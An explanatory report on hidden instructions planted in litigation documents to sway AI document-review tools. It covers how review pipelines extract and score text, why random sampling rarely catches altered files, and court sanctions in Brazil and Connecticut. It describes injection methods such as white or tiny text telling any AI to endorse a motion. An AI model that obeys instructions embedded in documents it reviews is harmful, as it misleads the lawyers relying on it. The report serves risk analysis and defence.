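# Planted text in discovery productions as a risk to AI-assisted document review

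## How AI reviews documents in a lawsuit, and how a document can carry instructions

Document review is the part of a lawsuit in which lawyers go through files to decide which ones matter. In the United States, and to varying degrees elsewhere, the parties to a civil case must give each other relevant documents and information before trial, a stage called discovery. A commercial dispute can involve hundreds of thousands of emails, contracts, chat messages and spreadsheets. Many legal teams now use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to rate and summarise the files before any person opens them.

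In discovery, much of the text that goes into the model comes from an opponent, who could include planted text, meaning words put into a document to change what a model says about it. How much an opponent could gain depends on how review tools work and which decisions lawyers hand over to them.

### Discovery, responsiveness and privilege

Document discovery usually begins with a written request. One company might ask another for all communications from a two-year period about a cancelled supply contract. The company that answers, called the producing party, searches its own files and hands over a set of documents, called a production. The receiving party gets the production and reads it. Both sides normally send requests, so each company is both a producing party and a receiving party.

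Before handing anything over, the producing party decides whether each document is responsive, meaning that it falls within the other side's requests. It also decides whether the document is privileged, meaning that the law protects it from disclosure, usually because it is a confidential communication between lawyer and client. US law gives similar protection to "work product", material that lawyers and clients prepare for litigation. The party produces the responsive documents that are not privileged. It normally withholds the privileged ones and lists them in a privilege log, so that the opponent can contest the claim.

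If a document is wrongly marked as not responsive, the opponent may never learn that it exists. An error on privilege can give the opponent a client's legal advice, and someone may read it before a court orders the document's return.

The receiving party's lawyers, by contrast, are looking for evidence, perhaps the few dozen emails in a production of 200,000 that show who knew what and when. The parties often sign an ESI (electronically stored information) protocol, which sets out how they will search, review and produce files. Within those terms, each side largely chooses how to read the files it receives.

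### One email's path through a review tool

Relativity, a Chicago software company whose platform many law firms and litigation vendors use, publishes enough documentation to follow a document from start to finish. It reports more than 250 customers and 1,800 projects for its AI tools, and it announced that its review and privilege tools would come with the standard product from 2026. During 2026 it also shortened the review tool's name from aiR for Review to aiR Review. Relativity's *aiR for Review* lists common uses of the tool, including a first pass over a party's own files, internal investigations and "analyzing productions from other parties".

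Suppose an email with a Word attachment sits in an employee's mailbox. The employer's legal team first collects it by copying it, along with everything else that might matter, out of the mail system. Relativity's software can collect from Microsoft 365 accounts and, as Relativity (2026) announced in May, from employees' conversations with Anthropic's Claude. A party that receives the email in an opponent's production skips this step and loads what the opponent sent.

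The software then extracts the text from each file. The model will work from this extracted text, which may differ from the page on a lawyer's screen. Relativity's *Processing profiles* describes settings that affect what the extracted text contains. Relativity's own engine is the recommended default for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, while an older alternative for Excel leaves out tracked changes. A scanned page is only a picture, so optical character recognition (OCR) has to read the text from the image. The software puts OCR text below any text it found in the file, normally with a separator line between them. It can also add the text from embedded pictures to the end of the parent document.

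Some extracted text is hidden, meaning that it is stored in the file but not visible to a person viewing the page. Most hidden text is innocent. ZyLAB's *Hidden Content*, a manual page for another review product, lists comments and speaker notes as examples of hidden content. It also warns that the product's viewer sometimes omits such content, so a search can find a word that the reviewer cannot see without downloading the original file. Because differences between the visible page and the extracted text are normal in litigation files, a difference alone is weak evidence that someone planted text.

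Next the legal team writes the review criteria, which tell the model what to look for. Relativity's *Developing prompt criteria* (2026) calls for an overview of the case, lists of people, organisations and jargon, and a description of what makes a document relevant. The company advises writing five to ten sentences for that description and limits the criteria to 15,000 characters in total. It recommends testing the criteria on 50 documents, comparing the results with human reviewers' labels, rewriting anything unclear, and then testing on another 50. The team repeats this until the model's answers reasonably match the lawyers' before running it on the full set.

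For the standard analyses, the software sends the model one document together with the criteria, waits for the answer, and then sends the next. According to Relativity, the model "reviews each document independently" and learns nothing from earlier ones. This limits the damage from planted text, which could distort the rating of the file that contains it but would not be part of the model's input for the next file.

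The model that rates the documents depends on the date and the place. In mid-2025 it was OpenAI's GPT-4o everywhere. On 30 May 2026 Relativity moved three types of analysis in the United States to GPT-5.1 and rewrote its own built-in directions to the model. Other commercial regions got only new directions. By late September the wider product suite used five models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and Relativity (2026) did not specify which product used which. The company warns that an update can change the output even when the customer's criteria stay the same. A test of how one version handles planted text may therefore be weak evidence about the version a law firm runs six months later, or in another country.

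Relativity's documentation on image handling has also changed. In February 2026 Relativity's *Best practices* (2026) described a tool that worked on extracted text alone, without formatting, embedded images or video. On 30 June Relativity (2026) added custom analyses, in which users write their own questions, for documents with extracted text and for image files in three common formats. Relativity's *Creating an aiR Review project* (2026) says that text analyses run on extracted text and a separate "Vision" analysis runs on image files. So the relevance rating of the email still depends on its extracted text, and neither analysis, as Relativity describes them, compares a Word or PDF page with the text extracted from it. Relativity advises customers to use the tool on documents whose extracted text accurately represents their content. A company has some basis for believing that about its own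 files, but it has to check an opponent's files or assume their extracted text is accurate.

The model gives each document a score from 0 to 4, where 4 means direct, strong evidence of relevance, 2 is borderline, and 1 and 0 are not relevant. It also provides a written rationale, a counterargument (what assumptions or extra facts might reverse the prediction) and up to five quotations from the document. According to Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* (2026), however, documents with low scores usually have no quotations. If planted text raises a trivial document's score, a lawyer will read the quoted passage and probably notice that something is wrong. But when planted text lowers an important document's score, the lawyer usually sees a low score with no quoted passage, among thousands of similar results.

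The software checks that each quotation appears in the text that went to the model, and replaces the score with an error if it finds no match. This protects against quotations that the model made up, but it doesn't test whether a passage that is in the document is honest.

Finally, people check a sample. Reviewers label a random selection of documents, and the software compares their labels with the model's predictions. Relativity (2026) reports three figures:

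- Recall is the share of the truly relevant documents that the model found.
- Precision is the share of the documents it marked relevant that really were.
- Elusion is the share of the documents it marked not relevant that were relevant after all.

By default the reviewers can see the model's prediction while they work, which, Relativity (2026) concedes, may bias them towards agreeing with it.

Sampling of this kind measures the general error rate well, but it is a poor way to find a few altered documents. If ten documents in a set of 100,000 carry planted text, a random sample of 1,500 will include at least one of them only about 14% of the time ($1 - 0.985^{10} \approx 0.14$). A reviewer who comes across one may well record it as an ordinary mistake by the model.

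### Why text in a document can act as an instruction

Prompt injection is the use of text to make a language model follow instructions that the people running it did not intend. In direct prompt injection, the attacker uses the model and types the instructions in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places them in material that someone else later gives the model, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. An opponent in a lawsuit has no access to the other side's review tool, so indirect injection is the relevant kind in discovery.

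Microsoft, whose cloud service runs the models that Relativity uses, traces the problem to the way applications join the user's instruction and the outside text into one input sequence. The model produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and every step can depend on anything in that sequence. If $c$ is the review criteria, $d$ the document and $y$ a possible answer, the model assigns $y$ the probability $P(y \mid c, d)$, and nothing in the mathematics limits instructions to $c$.

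Developers can mark where the document begins and train the model to treat what follows as material to read. Both measures help, but the marks are themselves part of the input, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the document. A well-built database program keeps commands and data separate so that a customer's name never runs as a command, while current language models have no equivalent guarantee.

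Relativity's list of error messages includes a harmless example of the same blurring. Relativity explains that, very rarely, the model may cite a passage from the review criteria as though it came from the document. This happens without any attack, because both texts are in one prompt and the model mixes them up.

Document review adds a difficulty because a document's text is supposed to determine its rating. As Microsoft points out, the reason for putting any text into a model's input is to influence the output. The designer wants the model to treat the text as evidence, not as instructions, but ordinary business writing is full of sentences that tell somebody to do something. Lawyers need the model to report those sentences, and sometimes to treat them as the most important thing in the file.

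Microsoft says the risk is inherent in how present models work and that detecting indirect injection with certainty is an open research problem. Its defences, which lower the odds of a successful injection, include carefully written system instructions, marking of outside text, and a classifier that screens input. The company also designs its products on the assumption that some injections will get through. Only testing can show how often a particular review tool would follow a planted instruction.

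An injection does not have to be hidden. Microsoft stresses that a plain text file can carry one, with no special file format or encoding. Hiding it is meant to keep the human reader from noticing.

Planted text can also be a false statement rather than an instruction, such as a claim in a memo that a product passed a safety test it had failed. A model that summarises the memo correctly has done what its user asked, and a lawyer reading the same page would be misled in the same way. Fabricated evidence of this sort is much older than AI, and lawyers have ways of testing it, such as comparing copies and questioning the author. The newer case is a false statement in hidden text, which the model includes in its summary but a lawyer who opens the document can't see.

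### Which decisions an opponent's text can reach

The exposure differs sharply between the two sides of a production, because of who wrote the files.

| Decision | Who makes it | Source of the text | Opponent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this document responsive? | Producing party | Mostly its own staff | Narrow: correspondence and quoted messages |
| Is it privileged? | Producing party | Mostly its own staff and lawyers | Narrow: the same |
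| Is this incoming document relevant, or key? | Receiving party | The opponent's files | Wide |
| What does it say, and what facts does it establish? | Receiving party | The opponent's files | Wide, and errors can carry into later work |
| What does the production show as a whole, and what is missing? | Receiving party | The opponent's files, several at a time | Wide |

The producing party makes most of the responsiveness and privilege decisions while reviewing its own files, most of which the opponent never touched. Correspondence is the exception, because companies that sue each other have often done business together and have years of each other's emails, draft contracts and invoices in their mailboxes. Microsoft names an email from attacker to victim as one of the ordinary routes for indirect injection.

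This route is of limited use because the opponent would usually have had to plant the text before there was a lawsuit. It also generally has its own copy of the email, so a wrong rating of that email hides little from the opponent. More is at stake when an employee forwards the email to a colleague or the company's lawyer with added comments, because the model may then receive the opponent's words and the internal discussion as a single text.

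Privilege tools have some protection against this because they use more than a document's wording. Relativity's *aiR for Privilege* describes a system that combines a language model with lists of known lawyers and law firms and an analysis of who writes to whom. People confirm its predictions along the way and do a limited manual review before production.

An opponent's words can also get into the review criteria. Relativity's tool can draft criteria from up to ten uploaded case documents, such as complaints and requests for production, which the other side may have written. The risk is probably small, because lawyers read these documents closely anyway, and the team sees the draft criteria and can test them against human labels before the full run.

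The receiving party is in a much weaker position, since nearly everything it feeds to the model comes from the opponent's files. The review determines which documents a lawyer will read. If the tool gives a damaging email a score of 1, the email may remain unread in the receiving party's database until the trial is over, even though the opponent produced it as the rules require.

Errors in one task can also carry over to the next. Relativity's Case Strategy product extracts facts from documents and summarizes them, one document at a time, then uses the results to write witness summaries and outlines for depositions (the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial). Relativity's *Generative AI considerations in aiR for Case Strategy* (2026) explains that this later step uses the extracted facts and document summaries, not the documents' full text. A false summary could therefore affect the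 questions a lawyer asks a witness, unless someone checks the original document. The company tells customers to have a person oversee the output and strongly recommends careful review.

Conversational tools put text from different documents into the same input, so the damage from planted text is no longer limited to the document that contains it. A lawyer using Relativity's *Assist (aiR Assist)* (2026) asks a question in ordinary language, and the software searches up to 300,000 documents and gives the model the passages that seem most relevant. Relativity suggests using Assist to check an incoming production against the original requests and find gaps, which means asking the model whether the opponent has withheld something, based on documents the opponent supplied.

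Assist also works only from extracted text, according to Relativity's *Frequently asked questions* (2026). A newer conversational product, claiR, is meant for lawyers rather than the e-discovery specialists who often staff these matters, and three firms are due to test it first, according to LawNext's *Relativity Announces claiR, a Conversational AI for Lawyers* (2026). Many lawyers have never had a reason to look at extracted text, which specialists are used to checking when a result seems odd.

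Microsoft worries most about data theft and actions the user never authorised. These consequences matter less for a tool that can only return a score and some prose than for one that can take actions. Relativity now lets outside AI assistants connect to and use its platform, and what planted text could do there would depend on those assistants' permissions.

Parties also tend to check their review of incoming documents less thoroughly than their review of documents they produce. A producing party may have to defend its methods to the opponent or a judge, so it has a strong reason to sample and measure. A receiving party usually answers only to its client for how it reads a production. In *Building Trust in AI Discovery with Streamlined Sampling*, Epiq, which sells review services, calls validation "optional but still beneficial" for incoming productions. That advice is reasonable for ordinary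 model error, since a missed document harms only the side that missed it, but it is harder to defend if the opponent may have helped cause the miss.

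## Three views of how serious the risk is

Lawyers who write about planted text agree that an opponent's words can reach the AI model, but they disagree about how serious the risk is. Most of their writing dates from August 2026, after Judge Walter M. Spader Jr. of the Connecticut Superior Court sanctioned Matthew Elliott, a self-represented plaintiff, for hiding instructions to AI systems in his court filings. Some concluded that every document from the other side is now suspect. Others think well-built tools and ordinary checking can contain the problem. A third group sees planted text as a new form of cheating that existing duties already forbid.

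Some people hold parts of more than one of these views. Most of the debate is about court filings, and those arguments may not apply to discovery productions. A filing is usually short and public, and a judge reads it. A production is usually far larger, goes only to the opponent and mostly stays out of the court's file.

### Any incoming document could corrupt the tool

Judge Spader's court does not use AI to review filings, so Elliott's instructions affected no ruling. Spader was more worried about people who do use AI to review documents. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes his warning that "any incoming document becomes a potential vector to corrupt output". His first example was an opponent's production.

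The case for alarm starts with the opposing party's motive. A litigant is reading text from an adversary who, as yuch85 writes in *Security for Legal SaaS*, has "an active incentive to undermine your analysis", whereas a company that runs a chatbot over web pages is mostly reading text by strangers who don't care what the chatbot concludes.

The failure would also be silent. Aaron Patton, who used the phrase "linguistic malware" in a LinkedIn post in July 2025, a year before the Connecticut decision, pointed out that nothing crashes and no alert goes off. In Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), the lawyer Brendan Palfreyman adds that lawyers now routinely run incoming documents through AI, and that a skewed summary would come back "with no signal of why". Patton predicted that it was "only a matter of time" before linguistic malware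 appeared in e-discovery data, and the trade blog eDiscovery Today agreed. In 2025 this was little more than a forecast, and the blog ended its post by asking readers whether they had heard of any real-world examples.

Scott Schlegel, an appeals court judge in Louisiana, applied the argument to courts in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* in November 2025. He began with failed redactions, where a black bar covers a name on the page but a search still finds it. He argued that a language model that reads the same hidden layer may not be able to tell a direction in a court's standing order from one that a litigant has hidden in a brief. He imagined a summary that leans towards one side, an automated check that passes a defective filing, and a triage system that moves a case to the front of the queue.

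Schlegel presented this as a thought exercise, said he was no expert in AI security, and hoped he was wrong. He was writing about courts' tools, but his argument applies easily to discovery, with the review criteria in place of the standing order and the relevance score in place of the triage.

Andrew Lee and Philip Wood of the law firm Jones Walker go further. Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, argue that a lawyer's own software is a more dangerous target than a court's. They compare three incidents and conclude that the outcome depended on two things:

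- screening, meaning whether anything inspects the document before the model reads it
- capability, meaning what the software can do with the model's output

In the Connecticut incident, there was no AI model for the planted text to reach. A Brazilian labour court did use a model, but its screening system stopped the text. In the third incident, security researchers showed that a legal research assistant without adequate screening could display a counterfeit login page. Lee and Wood therefore consider a court's not using AI to be only a temporary protection. Receiving parties that use AI review tools no longer have that protection.

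Lee and Wood advise lawyers to rank their tools by what they can execute, which makes a stolen password a much more serious risk than a slanted summary. That ranking makes sense for a firm's security department, but it fits discovery less well because a wrong score alone can do serious harm there.

The claim that the profession is unprepared rests partly on timing. In June 2026, Connecticut adopted rules on AI in court filings to address fabricated citations. Spader wrote two months later that hidden instructions were "hardly imagined at the time". Lee and Wood say most AI policies now in force have the same gap, because they govern the model's answer but not the document it reads. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, tell in-house lawyers that their exposure is "on the reading side". Like Microsoft, they assume that some injections will succeed.

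Several of these writers work for firms that advise clients on AI risk, so they have some commercial reason to stress it. But their account of how a model mixes instructions with outside text matches Microsoft's.

### Good tools and human checking can contain it

Thomson Reuters makes the most concrete argument for containment, but it has a direct financial interest in the conclusion because it sells CoCounsel, an AI assistant for lawyers. Its *When a filing says one thing to the judge* explains that CoCounsel runs imported Word and PDF documents through OCR, which captures only what a person could see, so white text on a white page would never reach the model.

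If that description is right, the defence is strong. It removes the hidden text before the model reads anything, so it doesn't depend on which model the vendor uses or how well that model resists hidden instructions.

Other lawyers describe OCR differently. Harris Beach Murtha says that text extraction, whether by a parser or OCR, picks up every character regardless of colour or size. Bush and Gray also say that OCR can pick up text that people cannot see. Much of the disagreement probably arises because some products read a picture of the page and others read the characters stored in the file.

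Even on Thomson Reuters' account, the protection has limits in discovery. The company describes it for Word and PDF documents, but productions also contain emails, spreadsheets and chat messages. It does nothing about planted text in plain view, which a reviewer would see only by opening the document. A tool that reads only the visible page may also leave out comments and speaker notes, which can be evidence, so a vendor of general review software may have good reasons to keep them. Relativity, for example, still builds its review tool around extracted text, so what holds for CoCounsel may not hold for its competitors.

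Schlegel allowed for this view in his own essay. He wrote that courts' tools might already neutralise the risk and that vendors might strip hidden layers by default, in which case "the worry fades". Lee and Wood recommend that customers ask vendors before buying what the product strips from an uploaded file, what it flags, and whether it keeps a record of the flag that the customer can find later.

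Better models are another reason for confidence. Brainyacts' *Hidden text can undermine your AI*, a newsletter article that mostly warns of the danger, concedes that the simple attack it describes will likely fail in many modern tools. Its author got injections to work in trials with law students, but on consumer-grade products, and expects more sophisticated attempts in future. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) reports mixed results from lawyers' informal tests, in which some models quickly noticed and pointed out the hidden text and others did not.

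An opponent is also at a disadvantage compared with these testers, who could try again until something worked. A party planting text in a production generally can't see the other side's review criteria, may not know which model will read the documents, and gets no feedback on whether the attempt succeeded. Such an attempt could still succeed, but a success rate from repeated trials on a known system probably overstates an opponent's chances.

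Among the people who use the tools, the law firm Alston & Bird recommends comparing original files with what the AI reports about them and questioning overconfident claims. Thomson Reuters wants software to flag suspicious text and leave the decision to a person.

Checking the tool's output against the original documents works well for the fifty documents a lawyer will rely on at trial, since someone will read those anyway. It works badly for the tens of thousands that the tool has scored as irrelevant, because reading them all would undo the saving that led the firm to use AI. Lee and Wood object to relying on output checks at all, because a lawyer can't tell from an answer whose instructions the model was following. That goes a little too far, since a lawyer can catch a false summary by comparing it with the original document, even without learning the cause, but only if they have a reason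 to open that document.

### Existing duties already forbid it

In Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Brianne McClafferty reads the Connecticut decision differently, treating the technology as almost incidental. She singles out Spader's comparison of prompt injection to an ex parte communication, a private approach to the judge that the other side cannot see or answer. She writes that this comparison puts prompt injection within familiar principles of candour and procedural fairness, "not merely cybersecurity or technological misuse".

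Spader's argument is roughly that a filing's integrity depends on the reader seeing what the filer wrote, and hidden text for a machine prevents this. Spader also reasons that although Connecticut's new AI rule did not address the conduct, the duties of good faith and candour are much older than the rule, and a court has inherent authority to protect its own proceedings. Berman also quotes the judge as saying that "the wrong lies in the attempt", so it made no difference that no AI had read the filings.

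The judge also took an old-fashioned approach to intent. Elliott could have addressed any AI reader in plain, visible words that everyone could answer, so the judge treated his decision to hide them as evidence of a malicious purpose.

If this is correct, courts don't need a new offence or proof that a model was fooled. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026) describes the decision as an old rule applied to new technology. Alston & Bird reads it as a ruling that hidden communications with a court are improper whatever their content.

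The practical case for calm also rests on incentives. Lawyers who deceive a court or an opponent can lose their licences, and their client can lose the case, while the gain from planted text is uncertain. Planted text also leaves evidence with the receiving party, which keeps the file, can usually show who produced it, and may examine it again months later with better software. A dishonest party has other options, such as withholding the document and hoping that nobody notices.

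In discovery, the duty of fairness to the opposing party fits better than the ex parte comparison, because a production goes to the opponent, who is supposed to read it, and ordinarily no judge or judge's software is involved. Bush and Gray list discovery responses alongside filings as places where hidden instructions could bring sanctions, citing both candour and fairness. So the conclusion probably holds in discovery too, though on somewhat different grounds from Spader's.

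People who hold this view also don't think lawyers can ignore the problem, since conduct that plainly breaks a rule can still be common or hard to catch. Holland & Hart tells litigators to inspect discovery materials for invisible text, and Ward suggests checking the white space in an opponent's filing for hidden text.

### The questions that divide them

The disagreement is easier to see as a product of separate quantities. Let $p$ be the chance that a production contains planted text, $q$ the chance that the text then changes what the model reports, $d$ the chance that someone catches the change in time, and $h$ the harm if nobody does. The expected harm is roughly

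$$p \times q \times (1-d) \times h$$

People who sound the alarm mostly argue that $q$ is high and $d$ is low. Thomson Reuters claims that good intake brings $q$ close to zero for hidden text, and advocates of human review rely on a high $d$. Those who see planted text as ordinary misconduct have the best argument for a low $p$, at least among lawyers. All of them could be right about their own term. The terms also affect each other, because a party that expects to be caught is less likely to try.

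Five questions follow, four of them about facts and the last partly about who should bear the cost:

- Does anyone do it? Patton and eDiscovery Today predicted that it would turn up in discovery data. An absence of known cases would be some comfort, but only some, since a successful attempt would give the victim nothing to report.
- Does planted text change a model's judgement? The relevant test is whether it shifts a relevance score or a summary in a tool like the ones lawyers use, with realistic review criteria. Tricking a consumer chatbot is much weaker evidence.
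- Does anyone catch it? Spader noticed odd white space while working through the case on paper. Nobody prints a large production, so detection there depends on software or on a lawyer happening to open the right file.
- Do the rules deter it? Elliott hid more text after the court had warned him, though it was mostly nonsense and he had no law licence to lose. For lawyers the penalty is heavier, but its deterrent effect still depends on the chance of detection.
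- Who must guard against it? Spader put a duty on lawyers "to know and to review what they feed into these systems", according to Alston & Bird. Thomson Reuters puts much of the work on the people who build the tools. Ward points out that courts have already criticised lawyers for failing to notice an opponent's fabricated citations, which suggests that a receiving party may get limited sympathy if it never looked.

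## What has happened in courts and elsewhere so far

Between May and October 2026, judges in Brazil and the United States penalised lawyers or litigants in at least four cases for planting text aimed at AI models in documents filed with a court. In a fifth such case, two justices of Brazil's Supreme Court voted for a fine. No known reported case involves a discovery production, so the evidence that anyone plants such text in discovery is still indirect.

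Most of the commentary concerns two cases, *Barros v. Ribeiro de Lima* in Brazil and *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* in Connecticut. Both attempts failed, for different reasons.

### A labour claim in Parauapebas

Elisandro Martins de Barros brought an employment claim in Parauapebas, in the northern Brazilian state of Pará. He asked the labour court to recognise that he had been an employee and to award him severance, overtime and hazard pay. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* puts the claim at about 842,500 reais and describes it as an ordinary labour case. According to Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon*, the defendant never filed a response or appeared at the hearing.

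The petition that opened the Brazilian case contained hidden text addressed to AI systems. The judge, Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Junior, concluded that the claimant's two lawyers had meant it for any AI that the opposing party or the court might use. According to Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, the judge thought they wanted to cause a superficial response from the defendant or a biased draft judgment from the court.

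The first of those aims makes *Barros* more relevant to discovery than it may seem. Defendants respond to petitions, so the text fits an opponent's software at least as well as a judge's. Because the defendant was absent, no lawyer on that side had any reason to run the petition through a model.

The court did have a generative AI tool, Galileu, which a regional labour court in southern Brazil developed and labour courts elsewhere in the country now use. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026), the court that built the tool says Galileu detected the hidden passages, alerted the user and kept the text out of its own processing. Galileu did not recommend what to do next, and the judge examined the passages himself before acting.

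Sagin, who chairs the AI committee of the Mato Grosso bar, credits the judge with the discovery. The accounts are consistent if the alert came first and the judge confirmed it, which is roughly Zeller's version. The software probably did catch it. The court that built Galileu has an interest in taking the credit, but the *Nota Técnica* (2026), a technical note from the Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees Brazil's courts, gives the same sequence and attributes it to a different regional court.

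Galileu may not be typical. Sagin argues from public documentation that Brazilian courts rely mostly on human review, logs and training, and seldom on filters that clean a file before the model reads it.

On 12 May 2026 the judge fined the two lawyers jointly 10% of the claim's value, about 84,250 reais or 16,000 US dollars. The law allowed up to 20%. According to Sagin, the judge weighed the seriousness of the conduct and the need to deter it against the absence of actual harm. He also referred the lawyers to the state bar and to the regional labour court's disciplinary office. News coverage shows no appeal.

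Brazilian procedure normally leaves it to the bar to punish lawyers. The judge held that this rule protects lawyers when they are representing a client, and that sabotaging the court's systems is not part of that work. He didn't blame the client, who did not help draft the petition and still won part of his claim. Like Spader three months later, the judge treated the attempt itself as the offence.

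### A motion for default in Connecticut

Elliott sued the New York Bariatric Group in October 2025. His claims included privacy violations and discrimination (Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*). The chief clerk refused his request for a default, which is a ruling against a defendant who has failed to respond as the rules require. On 24 July 2026 he filed another motion for default, this one containing hidden text. According to the passages of the decision that Techdirt reprints, the text directed any AI model to agree with the motion and to work towards undoing the clerk's refusal.

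Odd white space in two filings gave Elliott away. According to Judge Spader's first order, they seemed to have more of it than his other pleadings, a difference a reader could notice only by comparing several of them.

Accounts differ on minor details. Bush and Gray credit the judge with finding the hidden text while reading on paper, while Koebler credits someone working for the court. Gizmodo's *Dude Reportedly Hides Prompt Injections in Legal Filing* dates the motion to 26 July, but the decision, which is the better authority, gives 24 July. Koebler gives an exact type size, but the published passages of the decision describe the type only as tiny.

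Gizmodo dates the order for Elliott to explain himself to 31 July and the hearing to 4 August. His further hidden messages came after that order, some on the morning of the hearing.

Elliott said in his defence that he had been auditing the court. According to Berman, he told the judge that some of his motions had come back with the single word "denied", and that he wanted to know whether anyone was reading them. He also said that he had meant to put the instructions in one filing, that he had copied part of them into a second by mistake, and that the later messages were a joke.

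He made his case more fully in an email to Koebler. He wrote that nobody would ever discover the instruction if the court used no AI, and that if the court did use AI, the instruction would confirm it, which was the purpose of the audit. He saw little abuse in either case.

Spader did not find Elliott's audit explanation credible, and it doesn't fit the facts. The court used no AI on filings and discovered the text anyway. An audit also needs only some sign that a machine has read the page, but Elliott used the text to ask for agreement with his motion and the reversal of a ruling against him. The text was addressed to any model that received the document, including one belonging to the defendant's lawyers, whom he had no reason to audit. The underlying concern is fair, since a litigant usually can't tell whether software has read a filing before a judge does.

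In his decision of 6 August, Spader cited *Barros* in support, having translated it with Google's Gemini. His sanction was milder than the Brazilian one. Elliott lost permission to file electronically and must now bring paper copies to the clerk's office, which Spader called the narrowest measure that would reliably work. Elliott paid no fine, his lawsuit continues, and he may still use AI to help draft his filings.

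Requiring paper filings works as a remedy because, as Alston & Bird point out, the tactic is inherently digital. A judge can impose that requirement on one person who files a few motions a month, but it would be strange for a production of 200,000 files, which the receiving party wants to be searchable by software.

Neither case shows how well planted text works, because in neither did a model get the chance to act on it.

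### More cases in Brazil

Within days of *Barros*, the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law, announced that it had found petitions with hidden prompts among its existing files. It planned to catalogue them with a view to imposing penalties, according to the Conselho Nacional de Justiça. The same month the IAB Nacional's *Indicação nº 61/2026 Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (2026), a proposal from a national lawyers' institute, described the practice as increasingly common and mentioned several episodes reported in the press. On 9 June the Conselho unanimously approved its technical note, which advises courts to treat the documents in a case file as untrusted data.

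Also in June, a judge in Sousa, in the north-eastern state of Paraíba, fined a lawyer a total of about 32,800 reais over hidden commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). An appeal judge refused the lawyer's urgent request to suspend the penalties, according to PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026).

The Supreme Court's first case came in September, when its technology office alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin to hidden text in an appeal by a public servant who had lost her post in a dispute over reserved places. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that the text ran to more than 400 words, appeared twice, and consisted of arguments for the appeal and a suggested outcome.

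The lawyer admitted it, but said that his client had known nothing and that he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not considered his point. Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted to fine him two months' minimum wage, about 3,200 reais. Zanin also said he doesn't use AI to analyse cases.

The explanation resembles Elliott's. Both men felt that nobody had properly read what they had written, and both addressed a machine although, as far as anyone knows, no machine was processing the text. That grievance is specific to courts. A party that planted text in a production would more likely want the opponent to overlook something, so the motives in these cases are a poor guide to how often parties would plant text in discovery.

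Some days later Moraes fined another lawyer 5,000 reais, in a case arising from the attacks on government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023. Court technical staff had found a hidden command in a defence petition. The lawyer denied putting it there. He told Freitas and Ramalho (*Moraes multa advogado por usar comando oculto de IA em petição*, 2026) that a colleague had given him the finished document to file, that his firm is large, and that nobody could establish who wrote which part. He said he would appeal.

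Whether or not his account is true, it would be much easier to believe about a document produced in discovery. A lawyer signs a petition, and the court can hold that lawyer responsible, but a production collects files from hundreds of employees, former employees, suppliers and customers over many years. Knowing who produced a file would not show who planted the text in it, or whether the producing party's lawyers knew.

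It isn't clear why so many of the cases come from Brazil. Brazilian courts use AI widely, so filers have a reason to plant text and courts have a reason to screen for it. The publicity around *Barros* may also have prompted technical staff to look for it. The apparent wave after May could therefore reflect more attempts, more searching, or both, and the published cases aren't enough to tell which.

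Most of the known cases are in Brazil, which has no broad pre-trial exchange of documents on the American model. A discovery case could hardly arise there, so the absence of such cases is uninformative. The United States has one confirmed court case in total. The precedents Ward finds involve academics, job applicants and the Brazilian lawyers, and none come from discovery.

### Résumés, preprints and a legal research tool

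Job applicants have been hiding text in documents for longer. Ward cites an August 2023 security blog post on hidden text in résumés. A 2026 study of 196,682 résumés found hidden instructions in about 1% of them, or some 2,000 résumés, which is far more than the number of known court cases. Still, that rate suggests that Alston & Bird put it too strongly when they write that applicants "routinely" submit résumés with concealed commands for hiring software.

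That 1% is not a reliable estimate for lawsuits. A lawyer may lose a licence for planting text, while a job applicant risks little more than rejection. However, the stakes in a large commercial case are much higher, which could make planting text more tempting. Each résumé also generally represents one person's decision, so the figure is closer to a share of people than a share of documents. If the rate carried over at all, one production in a hundred would contain planted text, perhaps in ten files out of 200,000.

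Academics are a closer comparison in one respect, because they have professional reputations to lose. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that it had found hidden prompts in 17 preprints, which are research papers posted online before formal review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions. The prompts asked AI systems for favourable reviews, and researchers have since tested whether such prompts sway AI reviewers.

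The preprints are some evidence that professionals with reputations to protect will sometimes try this. Their authors put the text in public documents that anyone could search. One co-author defended it as a way to counter lazy reviewers who hand their work to AI, which is close to Elliott's audit defence. The comparison with lawyers is imperfect, because the rules on such prompts were less settled in 2025 than a lawyer's long-established duty of candour. Seventeen is also a small number compared with the many thousands of papers that appear every month, and the newspaper's search found examples but did not measure how common they are.

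The counterfeit login page that Lee and Wood describe involved Vincent, a legal research assistant made by vLex. The security firm PromptArmor disclosed the flaw in December 2025, and vLex repaired it. There is no known victim. Unlike *Barros* and *Elliott*, the incident shows that a commercial legal product was vulnerable to planted text as recently as late 2025. But it provides little evidence of how planted text would affect relevance scores or summaries in a review tool.

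### Why the known cases undercount the successful ones

An attempt becomes known only when somebody finds the text, and being found is often why it fails, so the known cases skew towards failures. In *Barros*, Galileu's alert both stopped the planted text and made the attempt known. Had the text worked on a defendant's software, it would have produced a weak response to a labour claim, which is common enough in court that it might not have raised suspicion.

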